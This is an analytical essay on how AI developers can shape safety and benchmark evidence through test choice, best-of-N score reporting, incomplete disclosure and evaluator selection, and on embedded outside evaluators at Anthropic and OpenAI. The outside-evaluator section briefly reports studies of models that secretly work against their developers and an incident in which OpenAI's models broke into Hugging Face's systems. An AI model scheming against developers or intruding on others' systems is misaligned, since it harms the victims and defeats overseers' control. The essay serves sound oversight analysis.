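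The same thing can happen with the earlier payoffs. The approver gains 100 points from a safe release and loses 600 from an unsafe one, so it approves only if it thinks the probability that the assistant is unsafe is below one in seven. Its initial estimate is 0.2, which means it refuses unless evidence brings the estimate below that threshold. The developer wants approval whether or not the assistant is safe.

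With a perfect test, the developer would win approval for the 80 safe systems in every 100. It can do better with a test that passes every safe system and two thirds of the unsafe ones. About 93 systems would then pass and win approval, of which 13⅓ would be unsafe. That is one in seven, the share at which approving and refusing are equally good for the approver. (If the approver refuses in a tie, the developer only has to make the test slightly stricter.) The approver's net gain is 80 × 100 − 13⅓ × 600 = 0, so it gains nothing from the test, even though nobody has deceived it.

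If the approver had put the risk at 10%, it would have approved the assistant without any test, so the developer's best choice would have been not to test. But test A, which catches 90% of unsafe systems, would still have been worth 45 points to the approver.

The approver can avoid this by setting its terms first. If it refused to consider any assistant that hadn't taken test A, the developer would take the test, because even a 74% chance of approval is better than none. The approver would then gain 60 points on average.

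A weak test may look thorough. For example, an approver would learn little from millions of short, supervised sessions if the assistant does most of its harm in long, unattended ones. The approver therefore needs to know what share of unsafe systems the test would catch, which the developer could estimate by running the test on models with known faults.

### What a test is worth to the company and to everyone else

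Real developers lose something when a release goes wrong, but often less than the total loss. Suppose the developer bears 200 of the 600 points lost in an unsafe release, and customers and others bear the rest. Counting only its own losses, the developer expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 points from releasing without a test, so it would release by default. With test A, it would release 72 safe systems and 2 unsafe ones in every 100, for an average of 68 points. Test A is therefore worth 28 points to the developer, compared with 60 to an approver who counts the whole loss.

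| Test | Value to the developer | Value to an approver who counts the whole loss | Gain to everyone if the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (catches 90%, some false alarms) | 28 | 60 | 100 |
| B (catches half, no false alarms) | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| C (catches a fifth, no false alarms) | 8 | 0 | 24 |

The last column is larger because, without a test, the developer would release everything, with an average loss of 40 points for everyone combined. Test A turns that into an average gain of 60. Test C is useless to an approver who would refuse anyway, but it prevents some harm if the developer decides.

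If test A required effort and delay worth 30 points, the developer would skip it. If A required only 10 points more than test B, the developer would still choose B, although everyone together would be better off with A. If the developer had to pay for the whole loss, its best choice would also be the best choice for everyone together, but a company may not have enough money to pay for a catastrophe.

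### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also run a good test several times and publish only the best result. Suppose five versions of a model are equally good, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that selected results can be more informative than random ones, depending on how the random errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of five scores varies less than a single score. For example, when a single score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five has a standard deviation of 1.3. A reader who knows the score is the best of five can subtract 2.3 points, the average gain from selection, and get a better estimate than one random score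 would give. If luck occasionally raises a score by a very large amount, the best score can be less informative than a random one.

The average of all five scores would be better still, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. A reader who doesn't know how many versions the developer tested can't make the correction.

AI companies and researchers have argued about this in the case of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site before release, including 27 from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The site published a score only for the version that a company released.

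To measure how much luck was involved, the researchers entered the same small model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. With margins of error this wide, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average.

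Nobody outside Meta and LMArena can calculate the real effect, because the other scores are unpublished and the versions probably weren't equally good. A simulation by Singh and colleagues doesn't establish it either. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena points out that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

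New votes remove the luck for the same reason that unseen test cases do. But a company may announce its score before many new votes have come in, and a benchmark score in a launch announcement never gets this correction. LMArena also argues that helping companies find their best version is good, which is true when the top-scoring version is actually better, but not when its lead comes from luck.

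LMArena denied favouring large companies, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could submit several versions. If a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to mark its score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every score permanently and limit private versions, for example to three at a time. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies didn't address the unpublished scores. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, and several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

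Private testing also gives companies data. When the researchers entered three versions instead of one, the share of the site's prompts they received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they increased the site's share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as its judge, so the gain may not carry over to the site. The result is still a reason to be careful with a company's score on a test if the company has trained on data from that test.

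### What developers report

Missing details can make a published score hard to interpret even if the developer chose it fairly. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting that another evaluator would need to repeat the test.

The limit on the model's output was missing in 95.6% of cases. The AI Security Institute's experiments found that extra tokens can raise a score considerably, so a reader often can't tell whether a low score on a hacking test reflects the model's ability or a small token budget.

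Both the developer and an outsider had reported a result for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The outsiders' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' included none. For 98.2% of all combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time, though the threshold does not account for chance variation.

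These gaps don't prove that developers hid bad results. The database draws on other collections, so it may lack details that a company published elsewhere. Independent results were also more common for safety than for other subjects. The developer was the only source of a result in 0.8% of cases on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for agents. Readers can't learn from the database how many tests a company ran but never reported, which they would need to know to interpret missing results.

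### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

A developer can partly address this problem by publicly registering its plans before testing, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. A useful registration would name the test, the versions and number of runs, the result that would stop the release, and a date for publishing the results. If the developer then published no results, outsiders would know that it had planned a test and could infer that the results were probably unfavorable. Such registration is still rare. In Reuel and colleagues' database, the field for a link to a registration was empty for every benchmark.

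Registration prevents a developer from picking the luckiest score afterwards, but it doesn't make the test stricter. The developer in the approval example could register its weak test, run it as planned and win approval 93% of the time. It could also try ten tests privately and register the one its system passed. Rerunning that test would remove the benefit of luck, but not of choosing a test that misses the system's faults. The approver therefore has to choose the test, or at least set a minimum share of unsafe systems that the test must catch.

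Reporting standards make it easier to judge a test afterwards. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department responsible for industry, asks evaluators to state at least:

- what the test is for and which uses it covers;
- how it works;
- which model and settings they tested;
- how uncertain the result is and where it may not apply;
- any conflicts of interest.

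This list would fill many of the gaps in the database. However, it doesn't include the number of tests that the evaluator ran but didn't report, so a developer could follow it and still publish only its best result.

The same guide recommends keeping some test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that secrecy may have side effects. The paper simulates a market with six AI companies, in which benchmarks reward somewhat different abilities from those customers need. Secret questions brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. The simulation is highly simplified, and the researchers use it to generate hypotheses rather than predict what companies will do.

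A regulator could also make submitting a bad system unprofitable. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers licences whose value to the company depends on its test results. The company pays a fee to enter the market, and the regulator sets the terms so that only a company with a compliant system can expect to earn the fee back.

An application fee can deter developers that know their system is unsafe without deterring those that haven't checked. Suppose approval is worth 100 points to a developer, the application fee is 70 points, and the test is the weak one from the approval example. Ignore any later loss from an unsafe release. A developer that knows its system is safe expects to gain 30 points. One that knows its system is unsafe has a two-thirds chance of passing, which is worth only 67 points, so it would not apply. A developer that hasn't checked,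 and knows only that there is a 20% chance of a fault, would pass 93% of the time, so it would expect to gain 23 points and would apply.

The paper also proves that a regulator can exclude every non-compliant company and keep every compliant one only if every mixture of failing systems also fails. Suppose a rule requires at least 80% accuracy on both medical and legal questions. One model gets 95% on medicine and 70% on law, and another gets the reverse, so both fail. If a company sent each question to one of them at random, it would get 82.5% on both subjects and pass. A rule with a list of separate requirements often has this weakness. The regulator can close the loophole by making the rule stricter, but it will then exclude some companies that meet the original requirements.

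### Outside evaluators with inside access

None of these rules lets an approver see what a developer chose not to publish. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes outside assessment.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

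Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised employee-level access, but the company's first programme is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The table compares the terms of the other three with those of two evaluators at Anthropic.

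| Evaluator | What it examines | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; METR sets its priorities within that run | METR; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
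| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers | Apollo; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A selection of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce; OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A candidate model is internal until the company releases it, so the ban on publishing results about internal models means the public could learn nothing about it from this pilot in time for the release decision. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive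 the full findings.

Evaluators' access to staff is also limited. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and criticised the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees.

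Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation, and notes that the company admits the scope is narrower than METR proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Mowshowitz also thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes it because the evaluators are credible and the questions are important.

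Developers also choose their evaluators. Suppose five firms each estimate the coding assistant's failure rate with an independent error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. If the true rate were 6 per 10,000, the lowest of the five estimates would typically be about 3.4, which is under the limit of 5. A developer that could guess which firm would be most lenient could therefore get a favourable report from an honest evaluator.

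Payment may create a similar problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing power, equipment and workspace.

Redactions are less misleading if readers know how much they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what the report noted. In METR's November report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, however, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. Readers could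 learn METR's conclusion but had to trust its judgement about evidence they couldn't see.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors first.

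### Why developers should still choose some of the tests

Taking every choice away from developers would also make the evidence worse. Developers know how they trained a model and where earlier versions failed. They also have data that outsiders lack, such as the recent private conversations that gave OpenAI more accurate forecasts than public conversations did.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) weigh this advantage against the conflict of interest. They consider tests developed by governments, government contractors, independent groups with grants, and AI companies. They first identify who can develop a particular test and then who is suitable, so the answer can differ by risk.

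Outsiders may also be slow or short of staff. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones reported that they initially had two days on site, and six in total. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. An approver that waited for outsiders to design and run every test might delay a safe system for months or get a hurried report.

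Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. A full account of how testers got a model to explain a weapon would help others do the same. ISED suggests giving the public a general description, trusted bodies such as governments more detail, and the developer the full findings so it can fix the fault. The developer may also need time to fix it before anyone publishes. OpenAI included such a delay in the principles it wants evaluators to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A fixed limit on the delay would stop a company from using it to hide bad news until after the release.

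An approver can leave much of the work to the developer and still make selective reporting risky by having an outsider repeat a random sample of the tests. Suppose the developer reports 50 tests, and 10 of the results are misleading because it reran those tests until they looked good. If the outsider repeats 5 of the 50, the chance of picking at least one of the misleading results is 69%. If the outsider repeats 10, the chance is 92%. For this to work, the developer must not know in advance which tests the outsider will pick.

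Repeating published tests can't uncover results that the developer left out. To find those, the evaluator needs the developer's internal records of all tests, including those on versions that were never released. The evaluator also needs the right to run its own tests, because the records won't include results for tests the developer chose not to run.
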